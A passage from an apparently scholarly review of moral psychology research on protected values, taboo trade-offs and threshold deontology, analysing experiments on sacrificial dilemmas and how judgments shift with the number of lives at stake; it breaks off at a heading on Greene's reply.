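The psychologist Philip Tetlock instead distinguishes taboo trade-offs from tragic ones. In his account, which Bartels summarises, people regard some goods as sacred and refuse to exchange them for secular ones such as money. Such an exchange is a taboo trade-off, and people react with contempt and disgust even to someone who considers it. Tetlock and colleagues write that "to compare is to destroy." A tragic trade-off sets one sacred good against another. When participants read about a hospital administrator agonising over which of two dying children should get the only available organ, they felt sad and judged him much more leniently,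 whatever he decided.

Sacrificial dilemmas trade lives for lives, so both the switch case and the footbridge case are tragic trade-offs in Tetlock's sense. His theory predicts that people will tolerate someone who weighs the numbers on the footbridge, but it does not explain why so many refuse to push.

### A penalty for taboo trades

Caspar Chorus, who studies travel choices, and his colleagues brought Tetlock's idea into a weighted model by subtracting a penalty whenever an option involves a taboo trade-off:

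U = (weighted sum of the option's features) − τT

T is 1 if the option involves a taboo trade and 0 otherwise, and τ is the size of the penalty. Suppose a road scheme would cut each household's taxes by €200 and cause one extra death a year. With invented weights of 0.01 per euro and −1 per death, the scheme scores 2 − 1 = 1 against 0 for doing nothing, so an ordinary weighted model predicts that people will accept it. Adding a penalty of τ = 3 lowers the score to −2, so the model predicts that they will reject it.

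The penalty applies once to making the trade, regardless of the number of deaths. A scheme that causes one death is acceptable only if it cuts taxes by more than €400, but a second death requires only another €100. An ordinary weight on deaths cannot produce this jump, so people whose choices show one probably object to the trade itself as well as to its results.

But the penalty is still a number that works like the fixed amount Zamir and Medina subtract for breaking a constraint. A tax cut of €500 brings the total to +1, so the model predicts that people will accept the death. The model can therefore show that people treat some trades differently, but not that they consider any forbidden.

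### Strong opinions, weakly held

Baron himself doubts that protected values are as absolute as they sound. In Bartels's example, a society that accepted no trade-offs against human life would need a national speed limit of 15 miles an hour and cars made of foam. People who say they would never trade off human life still accept the risk of driving to work.

Baron and Leshner (2000) examined whether people who say they refuse a trade-off still refuse it when given counterexamples. According to Bartels, they found that people with protected values would sometimes accept a tiny harm for a massive benefit. They described such values as "unreflective overgeneralizations" and concluded that these values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

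Someone who says she would refuse a trade-off "no matter how great the benefits" and then accepts it has contradicted herself and is not an absolutist. But that doesn't mean she simply adds up outcomes. She may have a threshold that she forgot because nobody had mentioned a benefit large enough to reach it, or she may disregard very small risks while refusing larger ones. A good counterexample may also change her mind, in which case her first answer was sincere and the experiment recorded the change.

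People often change their answers even when nobody argues with them. Bartels gave participants the same 23 questions about protected values twice in one academic term, and the two answers to each question had an average correlation of only 0.35. If half of the participants claim a protected value each time, that correlation means about a third of participants switch sides, compared with half if they answered at random. Many people counted as absolutists in a single survey would therefore not describe themselves that way a few weeks later.

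### How the question changes the answer

Bartels and Medin tested whether people with protected values care less about consequences. They gave 74 students three problems that Ritov and Baron had used in 1999. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream. In another, sending a food convoy to a different refugee camp would save 1,000 people but cause 100 others to die. In the third, letting loggers cut down 100 square miles of old forest would save 1,000 square miles.

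Half of the students answered Ritov and Baron's original questions. Would you open the dam if it killed two species? What is the largest number of extinctions at which you would still open it? Bartels and Medin divided that number by 20 to get a threshold between 0 and 1. The other half answered a list of five yes-or-no questions, adapted from a study by Connolly and Reb, about opening the dam if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. Their threshold was the highest proportion they accepted, with a maximum of 0.9. Afterwards everybody answered the questions about protected values. The dissertation gives the average thresholds:

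| | Open question: no protected value | Open question: protected value | List: no protected value | List: protected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food convoy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Forest | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Dam | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

With the open question, students who had a protected value for fish would stop at about 7 extinctions on average, and the others at 12. With the list, the order reversed, and those with a protected value went up to about 13 and the others to about 9. The forest problem produced the same reversal. The differences for the food convoy were in the same direction but too small to be reliable, partly because 78% of the students had the relevant protected value, leaving few others for comparison. Across the three problems, students with more protected values had lower thresholds with the open question (a correlation of −0.57) and higher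 ones with the list (0.38).

Bartels and Medin attribute the difference to where each format directs people's attention. The open question makes people think about whether to cause harm at all. The list repeats the same question with different numbers, which suggests that some trade is appropriate and only the terms remain to be decided. In an analogy they borrow from Daniel Kahneman, a person may be reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price, but if she decides to sell, her respect for it may make her hold out for the best price she can get.

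Bartels and Medin call a high threshold "quantity sensitivity", but the scores don't quite measure that. A student who says yes to all five questions on the list gets the top score without responding to the numbers at all. Bartels and Medin acknowledge in a footnote that Baron had raised this point. The reversal shows that students with protected values were more willing to act when they saw the list, but not that they paid closer attention to how many species would die.

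The averages limit how many students can have refused everything. The highest possible score on the list was 0.9, so for students with a protected value to average 0.66 on the dam, at least 73% of them must have said yes at least once, and at most 27% can have refused at every level. The limits are 28% for the food convoy and 17% for the forest. With the open question, up to 66% of students with a protected value could have refused any extinction at the dam. So when students worked through the list, most of those who called the harm unacceptable whatever the benefits had just agreed to cause some of it.

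### Seeing both choices at once

Bartels then examined what else makes people set a rule aside. In his first experiment, 71 students rated how willing they would be to sacrifice one person in each of 14 dilemmas, on a scale he converted to run from 0 to 1. In the standard version, one death would save five others. A "vivid" version added a line, such as a description of the victim pleading, and a "catastrophe" version raised the number saved to nineteen. Each student saw all three types but only one version of any dilemma. Average willingness was 0.45 in the standard version, 0.37 in the vivid one and 0.54 in the catastrophe one.

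Students who agreed more with absolute principles, such as "One should never psychologically or physically harm another person", were less willing to sacrifice anyone (a correlation of −0.32 across all the dilemmas). In the catastrophe version, the correlation was weaker, at −0.19, and no longer statistically significant. Stated principles predict refusals to some extent, but less well when more lives are at stake. Willingness depended far more on the dilemma than on the version. Willingness to push a man off a footbridge reached only 0.27 even when this would save nineteen lives, while willingness to flip the switch was 0.73 with five lives to save.

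In the next two experiments, students judged government officials. Faced with a disease that would kill 600 children, one official refuses to use a vaccine because she does not want to kill any child with it, and all 600 die. Another calculates that the vaccine will kill 480 of them and uses it anyway. Bartels had 48 students rate such decisions one at a time, from 1 for strong disapproval to 8 for strong approval. About two months later, 32 of them returned and rated the two decisions side by side. These are the average ratings in the vaccine problem:

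| | Vaccinate: no protected value | Vaccinate: protected value | Do nothing: no protected value | Do nothing: protected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Side by side | 6.1 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

When students with the protected value saw the decisions separately, they thought vaccinating was worse than letting all the children die. When they saw them side by side, they clearly preferred to vaccinate. In the other six problems, about matters such as trees, jobs and the poor, students who saw the decisions side by side also preferred the harmful act, whether or not they had a protected value.

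The comparison drew the students' attention to the one fact that favours vaccinating, the 120 surviving children, just as the vivid version of a dilemma draws attention to the victim's suffering. Neither presentation is neutral, so the comparison may not show what the students really thought. They were also approving of what somebody else had done, which is easier than deciding to do it.

### Constraints that yield, or no constraints at all

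These experiments are evidence against the idea that people who say "never" are mostly absolutists. An absolute ban should not depend on whether the question comes as a list or whether the alternative is in view. Bartels calls protected values "affect-backed constraints", meaning rules backed by strong feelings. People usually follow these rules but may reluctantly break them when the consequences dominate their attention.

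That does not rule out threshold deontology. Bartels describes an experiment by Nichols and Mallon in which pushing a man to his death would stop a virus from killing billions of people. While 68% of participants said that pushing him broke a moral rule, only 24% said that it was wrong, all things considered. So at least 44% thought that the act broke a rule but was not wrong overall. These people could hold a constraint with a threshold below billions of lives, but they could also regard the rule as a useful guide that good enough results override, as many consequentialists do.

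The students who accepted extinctions and then called them unacceptable may also be less confused than they look. The standard question contains the phrase "money or something else", and because money comes first, a student may have thought she was being asked whether anyone may wipe out a species for profit, and answered never. She can still accept killing two species to save twenty, which is a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one, without contradicting that answer. Bartels notes that his results are compatible with Tetlock's theory because every trade in his problems was fish for fish, trees for trees or lives for lives. None involved money, so his experiments could not have refuted the claim that people refuse to sell such things.

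## Experiments that vary the number of lives saved

If people's moral constraints can give way, we should be able to find out when. The obvious experiment keeps the act the same and varies how many people it kills and saves.

An absolutist refuses to kill, however many people it would save. A simple consequentialist agrees to kill one person whether that would save two people or a hundred, because either way the act saves more people than it kills. A threshold deontologist refuses at low numbers and agrees at high ones, and so does someone who weighs lives but puts extra weight on killing. If the deontologist's threshold is a ratio of lives saved to lives taken, it is also a weight, so the two may switch at exactly the same number.

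*Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) predicts that utilitarian answers will become easier as the number of people saved rises, and says that the number should be irrelevant if moral judgment is purely deontological. But a consequentialist who believes the story and makes no mistakes would already agree to sacrifice one person to save two. Higher numbers would make a consequentialist more likely to agree only if her answers are noisy or she doubts the sacrifice would work.

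### Arguments about thresholds

The main argument for a threshold is that both simpler views have implications few people can accept. An absolutist must let everyone in a large city die rather than kill one innocent person, and a consequentialist must be willing to kill one person to save two. Someone who accepts a threshold can avoid both implications. Deontologists also agree that deaths are bad and that people in danger have some claim to help, so it would be odd if a million such claims had no more force against a constraint than five.

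Philosophers who accept thresholds have usually set them very high. Nelkin and colleagues mention Michael Walzer's exception for a "supreme emergency", Moore's for "extraordinary harms" and Nozick's for catastrophes. But the view doesn't require a high threshold, and a person could set hers at three lives.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has raised the best-known objections to threshold deontology. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes it as the view that consequentialist principles take over once enough lives are at risk. Why should they take over at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand? Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, summarizes Alexander's worry as the charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", and says that whether they are depends on a more basic issue about deontology.

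How hard a threshold is to explain depends largely on what a constraint is. If a constraint is a strong reason that normally outweighs the good an act would do, then enough good can naturally outweigh the constraint. If it excludes that good from consideration entirely, an idea deontologists borrow from Raz, then threshold deontologists have to explain why the thousandth life makes the other 999 count again. They can also say that the threshold is vague, like the boundary between bald and not bald. That would explain why they can't give an exact number, but not why the boundary lies in the thousands rather than the tens.

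Another of Alexander's puzzles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, involves putting an extra person in danger. Suppose that killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000, and that 999 are in danger. Someone could put one more person in danger, then kill someone else to save all 1,000. One person dies instead of 999, and the killer seems to have respected the threshold.

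The natural reply is to judge the plan as a whole. The newcomer would have been safe without it, so she does not count among the people it saves, and the total is still 999. This reply doesn't help if the thousandth person wanders into danger by accident. Her arrival then does make the killing permissible, and the victim may reasonably ask why his life should depend on it. Any view on which numbers matter has some person whose arrival changes the decision. For a weigher, the two options are almost equally good at that point, so the choice between them matters little. A threshold deontologist who does not weigh can't say this, because just before the newcomer arrived she thought that 999 people had to be left to die.

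It is also unclear how to reason beyond the threshold. If consequentialist principles take over at 1,000 lives, it becomes permissible to kill 999 people to save 1,000. A threshold on the ratio of lives saved to lives ended rules this out. Nelkin and colleagues also argue for using the ratio because killing 100 to save 200 seems equivalent to a hundred trades of one life for two. If each of those trades is wrong, it is hard to see how making all of them at once could be right. But a ratio threshold fits badly with an exception for catastrophes. Someone who will kill only if it saves at least a thousand people for each one killed must let a million die rather than kill 1,001.

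### Harry's plan

Ryazanov and colleagues tested whether people's answers depend on the number of lives saved. In Study 1, they recruited 110 people online. Each participant read one case about Harry, who can save people from a terrorist attack only if bystanders die, and rated from −5 to 5 how confident they were that Harry should go ahead. The researchers also converted the ratings into yes-or-no answers, counting anything above 0 as a yes and everything else, including an undecided 0, as a no.

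| Case | Average rating | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
| 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 2.04 | 81% |

In each of the first two cases, the number of people saved is one more than the number killed, but participants were clearly less confident about killing 99. In the yes-or-no answers, the gap between 27% and 48% was too small to be statistically reliable with only 26 or 27 people in each group, but the rise from 48% to 80% was reliable.

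If everyone has a single ratio threshold and the groups were alike, then 27% of people have a threshold at or below 1.01, 21% between 1.01 and 2, and 32% between 2 and 100. The remaining 20% have a higher threshold or none. These figures are rough, because the margin of error on each share in favour is 14 to 18 percentage points. Still, many people seem to have thresholds far below the scale of the catastrophes that philosophers describe.

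### Ratio or difference

In Study 2, the researchers kept the ratio of lives saved to lives lost at 2 and varied the net gain. One group of 135 people read about Harry killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200. If people cared about the net gain, many more should have agreed when it was a hundred lives than when it was one. The shares in favour were 49%, 48% and 59%, differences well within chance.

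A second group of 129 people read a more detailed story in which a missile is heading for a house. Bob can destroy the missile in the air with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people in the field below. For the same three pairs of numbers, the shares in favour were 80%, 80% and 77%.

The researchers acknowledge that these groups were large enough to detect only medium-to-large effects. The data from the first story are still compatible with a true rise of 30 percentage points between a net gain of one and a net gain of a hundred. The second story makes a large effect of the net gain less likely. These results, together with the strong reaction against killing 99 to save 100, favour ratios over differences.

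The gap between the two stories is more of a problem for the idea that each person has a threshold. At a ratio of 2, about 52% favoured Harry's plan and 79% favoured Bob's. Changing the story moved the answers almost as much as raising the number saved from 2 to 100 did in Study 1. Ryazanov and colleagues point to the amount of concrete detail. But Harry's plan also requires the bystanders' deaths, while Bob's rocket would work just as well if the field were empty. Under the doctrine of double effect, Harry's plan is harder to justify. If people have thresholds, they seem to have different ones for different ways of killing.

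### Risking lives and saving people who may be safe

Studies 3 and 4 used the missile story to find out whether a risk of death counts the same as a certain death. In Study 3, which had 616 participants, Bob's rocket had between a 1% and a 100% chance of killing the people in the field. The researchers changed the number of people there so that the expected number of deaths stayed the same. Bob might be certain to kill one person, for example, or have a 1% chance of killing a hundred. In Study 4, which had 603 participants, the deaths in the field were certain and the missile had between a 1% and a 100% chance of hitting the people it threatened. Here are the shares in favour at the two extremes, with about 40 people in each cell:

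| Expected deaths and rescues | Study 3: certain to kill | Study 3: 1% chance of killing 100 times as many | Study 4: certain danger | Study 4: 1% danger to 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 4 to save 5 | 64% | 78% | 72% | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 80% | 80% | 87% | 50% |
| Kill 1 to save 5 | 86% | 92% | 93% | 44% |

In Study 3, agreement rose with the expected ratio, and the probability of killing made no reliable difference. This is evidence against the idea that many people follow a rule that forbids killing but allows tiny risks of it. If they did, far more people should have accepted a 1% chance of killing a hundred people than the certain killing of one.

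Ryazanov and colleagues say that threshold deontology predicts these results. But elsewhere in the paper they note that it is not obvious what threshold deontology implies when the probability of harm is low and the possible harm is great. Multiplying deaths by their probability and weighing the result against lives saved does give a definite prediction, which Study 3 supports.

Study 4 goes against that prediction. When the danger was uncertain, people were much less willing to kill, even though the expected number of lives saved was the same. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people are averse to risk when they stand to gain, as they often are with money. They also suggest a deontological reason, that people may have a strict duty not to kill but much more freedom over how, or whether, to help others. Participants may also simply have thought that if the missile has a 1% chance of hitting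 the house, Bob will almost certainly have killed somebody for nothing.

A weigher might also hesitate in Study 4 if she gave each additional life saved slightly less weight than the one before, because she would then value 500 lives less than a hundred times as much as five. But if she discounted the deaths she caused in the same way, she should have preferred the gambles in Study 3 to certain deaths, and there is little sign of that preference.

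### How far the evidence goes

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that threshold deontology is the only theory consistent with all the answers. The answers do count against the simpler view that a fixed share of people are absolutists and the rest maximise the number of survivors. Every case in Study 1 saves more people than it kills, so if that view were right, the same share would agree each time. Instead, 27% agreed to kill 99 people to save a hundred and 80% agreed to kill one to save a hundred, which implies that at least half would agree in the second case but not the first.

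The 27% who accepted killing 99 could still all be consequentialists, and the 20% who refused to kill one to save a hundred could all be absolutists.

The results of Study 1 also fit a population of weighers. If some people treat a death they cause as barely worse than any other, some as up to twice as bad and some as fifty times as bad, the share who agree will rise with the ratio. Ryazanov and colleagues discuss a rival theory, Cohen and Ahn's subjective utilitarianism, on which people choose whatever has the most personal value to them. They prefer threshold deontology because it explains why people treat doing harm differently from allowing it, but an extra weight on the deaths one causes explains that too. They also leave open what determines a person's "deontological weighting", the amount by which her calculation of expected value is offset. That amount is very close to what a weighted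 model estimates. They acknowledge that their data do not show that a threshold principle causes people's judgments.

Even the simple picture could be partly defended if people doubt the story. If a consequentialist thinks that Harry's plan has a 98% chance of working, she expects it to kill 99 people and save 98, so she refuses. She would refuse to kill one person to save two only if she put the chance below 50%, which is a lot of doubt. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* reports that participants mostly gave probabilities below 100% to outcomes that the dilemmas described as certain, and that these estimates correlated with their choices. They were also less confident that the five would survive in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, than in impersonal ones. Some refusals may therefore come from disbelief, although people may also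 doubt a plan because they already find it repugnant.

### Breaking a rule without doing wrong

The people who judged Harry's case said only whether he should go ahead, not whether he would be breaking a moral rule. Nichols and Mallon (2006) showed in *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Rules* that people can separate these two judgments, using a case of pushing a man to stop a virus from killing billions.

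In two other experiments, Nichols and Mallon removed most of the emotional force from the trolley cases by replacing the people with teacups. Participants still distinguished diverting a threat onto one cup from deliberately smashing a cup to stop the threat. Horror at violence can't explain that difference, since nobody gets hurt. Nichols and Mallon propose that people's overall verdicts draw on rules as well as emotional responses and costs and benefits.

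Researchers could combine the two designs by asking, at each ratio, whether Harry breaks a rule and whether he should act. If more people wanted him to act as the ratio rose, but just as many saw a broken rule, that would suggest that people recognise a constraint and think it can be outweighed. If fewer people saw a broken rule as the ratio rose, the rule itself would seem to have exceptions for large numbers.

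On the dual-process account, setting a constraint aside takes effortful reasoning about outcomes, so distracted or hurried people should agree to sacrifices less often. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient kill-save ratios ease up the cognitive demands on counterintuitive moral utilitarianism*, varied the number of people saved while giving participants a demanding second task or little time to answer. When one death would save 500 people, neither the task nor the time pressure reduced agreement. Ryazanov and colleagues object that in some of these scenarios the victim would have died anyway, so refusing protected nobody. If the result also holds for ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, it is evidence against the idea that people's quick reaction is always to refuse and that they consider the numbers only when they reason slowly. A weigher and a threshold deontologist should both find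 the choice easy at 500 to one, since that ratio is far from the point at which most of them would switch.

### Higher stakes

Alternatively, the number of lives saved might matter because people follow simple rules to save effort when little is at stake, but work out what is best when a mistake would be serious. On this view, which its proponents call resource-rational, a rule is a shortcut, and people who set it aside have switched to another way of deciding.

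Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested this with 200 people, each of whom read one story in a low-stakes or a high-stakes version. In the first story, a doctor has ten patients in line, and the first to arrive is not the most seriously ill. The patients' symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to treat the first arrival first and how acceptable it would be to treat someone else first.

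When the stakes were low, following the rule scored higher than breaking it (5.6 to 4.2). When they were high, breaking it scored higher (5.4 to 4.0). The gap in severity between the first patient to arrive and the sickest one was the same in both versions, so someone who gave one fixed weight to each step of severity and another to order of arrival should have answered both the same way. But someone who weighs severity against order of arrival might reasonably think that the step from serious to life-threatening matters more than the step from trivial to mild. Her answers would then differ between the versions even if she decided by weighing in both.

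In the other story, which was about property, a stranger offers Hank money to paint his neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. Instead of applying the rule against this, one could use virtual bargaining, which means imagining what the neighbours would agree to if Hank could negotiate with them. When the offer rose from $50,000 to $5 million, the rating for accepting it rose from 4.4 to 5.3. The rating for turning the stranger away fell less, from 6.4 to 5.9, and that change was significant only on a one-sided test.

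These averages could combine people who judge in very different ways. In *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted models to participants' judgments of a case that people could settle either by a rule or by virtual bargaining. About a third of participants followed the rule at low stakes and bargained at high stakes. Another third always followed the rule, and the rest always bargained. If moral judgments about killing are similar, an average may rise because a minority change their minds, while others follow a rule at every number of lives tested.

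Killing may be different. Killing 99 to save 100 was less popular than killing 1 to save 2, and killing 100 to save 200 was not detectably more popular. Both should have been more popular if higher stakes prompted people to calculate and calculating led them to maximise the number of survivors. Perhaps one death is already serious enough to make everybody think carefully.

### Asking one person about several numbers

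Other studies have found that agreement rises with the number saved, but not all of them bear on constraints. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (Tassy, Oullier and colleagues, 2013), the average probability of choosing the utilitarian action rose from 0.30 to 0.58 across four levels of benefit. But as Ryazanov and colleagues point out, participants were choosing which of two groups to save. An absolutist about killing could also respond to the numbers, because neither choice would require her to kill.

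*Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* compares the switch and footbridge cases. In both, participants were more willing to sacrifice one person to save fifteen than to save five, and the size of the increase did not differ reliably between the cases. If most people followed an absolute rule against pushing someone but not against diverting the trolley, the higher number should have made a difference only in the switch case. The result suggests that at least some people who refuse to push one person to save five would push to save fifteen.

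Researchers can observe such a change directly only by asking the same person about different numbers of lives saved. Each participant in Ryazanov and colleagues' studies judged a single case, so the studies could not directly show anyone crossing a threshold.

*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) repeated its dilemmas but varied the severity of the harm instead of the number of people. Its 94 English participants rated how likely they were to sacrifice one person for five in two versions, one where the train would kill anyone it hit and one where it would injure them severely but without life-changing consequences. Severity made no detectable difference in either the switch or the footbridge case, and a Chinese sample showed the same pattern. Someone with an absolute ban on killing, but not on injuring, should be much more willing to push a man who will recover,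 but on average participants weren't. This fits a ratio rule, because the harm shrinks equally on both sides, but it also fits a wider ban on attacking people.

Researchers can estimate a person's switching point by asking repeated questions. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave each participant many versions of a war dilemma. But asking about a series of rising numbers may lead people to think they ought to have a switching point, much as Bartels and Medin's list seems to have encouraged students to accept harms they called unacceptable. Comparing people's first answers with their later ones would show whether the questions are creating the switching points.

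## Dilemmas that allow a compromise

The bystander on the footbridge can only push the heavy man or leave him alone. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that choosing in such a case means giving one principle precedence over another. Someone who would rather satisfy both principles in part cannot express that preference. Varying the number of lives doesn't help, because a person whose preferred balance shifts gradually will still seem to jump from one extreme to the other.

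Some psychologists think that no middle ground would feel right anyway. People can often settle a conflict between two desires by weighing one against the other. But Cushman and Greene (2012), in *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure*, suggest that such dilemmas resist resolution because some psychological systems produce "absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences". Greene compares the reaction to the prospect of killing an innocent person to an alarm, not a currency that people can exchange for lives saved. Cushman and Greene called this idea speculative and asked for a test.

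### A war with a middle option

Guzmán and colleagues designed their war dilemma as that test. Country A is certain to defeat country B, but it can end the war in different ways. Conventional fighting would kill millions of soldiers, about half from each side. Bombing B's cities would kill civilians and make B surrender sooner, which would save soldiers. Country A can also combine the two. In one scenario, participants chose among these outcomes:

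- 6 million soldiers and no civilians die
- 5 million soldiers and 1 million civilians die
- 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians die
- 2 million soldiers and 3 million civilians die
- no soldiers and 4 million civilians die

The 1,745 participants, all American adults, each responded to 21 such scenarios, in which killing civilians saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers per civilian. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes. Killing all the civilians always minimised the total number of deaths.

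Everyone answered the 21 scenarios twice. In the baseline version, B's civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers on both sides were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Participants fell into four groups:

| | Civilians supported the war | Baseline | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised at least once | 57% | 64% | 47% |
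| Switched between the extremes | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Always killed all the civilians | 29% | 17% | 10% |
| Always killed no civilians | 9% | 14% | 36% |

Altogether, 71% of participants compromised in at least one version. Few of these compromises can have been mistakes, because 85% of those who compromised did so at least three times, and the average was nearly nine times out of fifteen. Most participants therefore treated the ban on bombing civilians as negotiable.

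### A test of consistency

Guzmán and colleagues also tested whether each person's answers were consistent, using the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which economists apply to shoppers' choices. The test assumes that someone who picks one outcome when another was available finds it at least as right. It also assumes that saving more people from one group is better if no fewer are saved from the other. A person's choices violate the axiom if these comparisons together imply that one outcome is both better than another and no better than it.

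Two choices are enough to produce a violation. Suppose that 5 million soldiers and 4 million civilians are at risk, and a participant saves all the soldiers and spares no civilians. She could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 3 million soldiers, so she has revealed that 0 civilians and 5 million soldiers is at least as right as 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers. In another scenario, with 6 million soldiers and 2 million civilians at risk, she spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers, although she could have saved all 6 million soldiers and spared no civilians. Saving 6 million soldiers is better than saving 5 million, so she has revealed that 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers is better than 0 civilians and 5 million soldiers, which contradicts her first choice.

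The test describes an outcome only by who survives. Sparing 1 million civilians means killing 3 million in the first scenario but 1 million in the second. Someone who cares how many people the bombs kill, as well as how many survive, might not see these as the same outcome.

Between 71% and 78% of participants, depending on the version, never violated the axiom. Among people who compromised, 58% to 64% never did. Almost none of the simulated participants who answered at random avoided violations, and their median was 61 out of a possible 152. By comparison, when Guzmán and colleagues took perfectly consistent sets of answers and changed one answer in each at random, fewer than 40% of the sets remained free of violations.

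### The fitted function

To estimate how much civilians and soldiers counted, Guzmán and colleagues averaged everyone's answers to each scenario and fitted a function to the averages:

v = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians. The elasticity σ measures how strongly the answers respond when each civilian killed saves more soldiers. In the baseline version, α was 0.61 and σ was about 2, which simplifies the function to

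v = √(0.61*c*) + √(0.39*s*)

Suppose the choice is between the lives of 2 million civilians and 6 million soldiers, and each civilian killed saves three soldiers. An option that spares *c* million civilians then saves *s* = 6 − 3*c* million soldiers. At the best option, sparing slightly more civilians adds exactly as much to *v* as the resulting deaths of soldiers take away. This happens when *s*/*c* = 3² × 0.39/0.61, or about 5.75. Substituting 5.75*c* for *s* gives 5.75*c* = 6 − 3*c*, so the best option spares about 0.7 million civilians and saves about 3.9 million soldiers.

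The weights changed sensibly with consent. The weight on civilians was 0.49 when they had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Individuals were mostly consistent too. In 69% of cases, a participant never sacrificed more members of a group when they were unwilling than when they were willing.

But, like the Moral Machine's averages, the function may not describe any individual participant. If 34% of people refused to kill any civilians and 66% killed them all, the average would also be about 0.7 million civilians spared and 3.9 million soldiers saved. The averages therefore can't show whether anyone compromised, but Guzmán and colleagues also reported individual answers, which show that many people did.

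### Why a constant weight never produces a compromise

Suppose instead that someone counts each civilian as 0.61 and each soldier as 0.39 and simply adds them up. When each civilian killed saves three soldiers, killing a million civilians costs 0.61 and gains 3 × 0.39 = 1.17. The trade is just as good for the second million as for the first, so she carries on until there are no civilians left. If each civilian killed saved only 1.2 soldiers, the gain would be 0.47, and she wouldn't kill any. She switches from one extreme to the other at a ratio of 0.61/0.39, or about 1.56. Here are both models' scores for the three options that participants saw in the three-to-one scenario:

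| Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Constant weights | Fitted function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 1 million | 3 million | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| 0 | 6 million | 2.34 | 1.53 |

A deontologist with a ratio threshold of 1.56 would make the same choices as the person with constant weights, so compromises are evidence against both accounts. Only 5% to 8% of participants switched between the extremes without compromising. A model with a constant weight for each life, like the one Kim and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine answers, might predict someone's forced choices well but be wrong about what she would do with a middle option.

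The fitted function allows compromises because each additional million people spared in a group adds less to the score than the last. Sparing the first million civilians adds 0.78, and sparing the second adds only 0.32. People may choose compromises because they think it unfair for one group to bear the whole loss. The function would also fit their choices if they valued the second million lives less than half as much as the first, though that would be an odd view.

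### Rules that pass the test

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind contains a "moral trade-off system", which unconsciously ranks the available outcomes and picks the most right one. They argue that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect the axiom, but an inflexible rule can do so in their own 21 scenarios.

A participant who always picks the middle option on the list, or whichever saves more soldiers when two options are equally close to the middle, would compromise in all fifteen scenarios that allow it and never violate the axiom. Her choices would also maximize the product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, with ties going to the option that saves more soldiers, even though she hardly looked at the numbers.

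Another participant who follows a moral constraint can pass too. She might insist on sparing at least a million civilians and then save as many soldiers as possible. She also compromises fifteen times without a violation, but she would never trade the first million civilians for any number of soldiers.

Most people probably followed neither rule. On average, participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. The middle-option rule saves roughly half the soldiers whenever a compromise is available. With 7 million soldiers at risk, the rule of sparing a million civilians saves 71% of the soldiers at a ratio of 1.4 but only 43% at 3.5. People who compromised also chose a middle option in only 58% of the scenarios that had one. Still, the rules show that someone can pass the test without weighing. Someone following a simple rule also doesn't have to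 keep track of comparisons, which weakens the argument that conscious reasoning could not have produced such consistent answers because it would have to track up to 435 of them.

The simulated participants that Guzmán and colleagues used for comparison were also easy to beat. One type took each of its 21 answers from a randomly chosen participant, so it combined the views of people who disagreed. Another type took its answers from people who chose only extremes, then added compromises at random. Anyone with a settled way of answering should do better than either. The test is good evidence that most people's compromises were orderly rather than random, but much weaker evidence of how they reached them.

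The 367 participants who never compromised, giving the same extreme answer to every question in both versions, satisfy the axiom automatically, so it can't be used to tell how they made their choices. Those who never killed a civilian may believe in an absolute ban, but they may also value one civilian above seven soldiers, the highest ratio in the survey, or give soldiers no weight at all. A scenario in which country A could save a million soldiers without harming any civilians would identify people who give soldiers no weight, because they wouldn't care whether it did so, but none of the 21 scenarios offered this choice.

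Comparing the two versions reveals more about the refusers than the axiom does. When the soldiers had volunteered, 36% of participants refused to kill civilians in any of the 21 scenarios, compared with 14% in the baseline version, where the soldiers were conscripts. If the people who saw the volunteer version were typical in their baseline answers, at least three in five of its refusers were willing to kill civilians to save conscripts. So even 21 refusals are weak evidence that someone follows an absolute ban. These refusers may still have been following a narrower rule, such as never killing civilians to save soldiers who have accepted the risk.

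### Greene's reply

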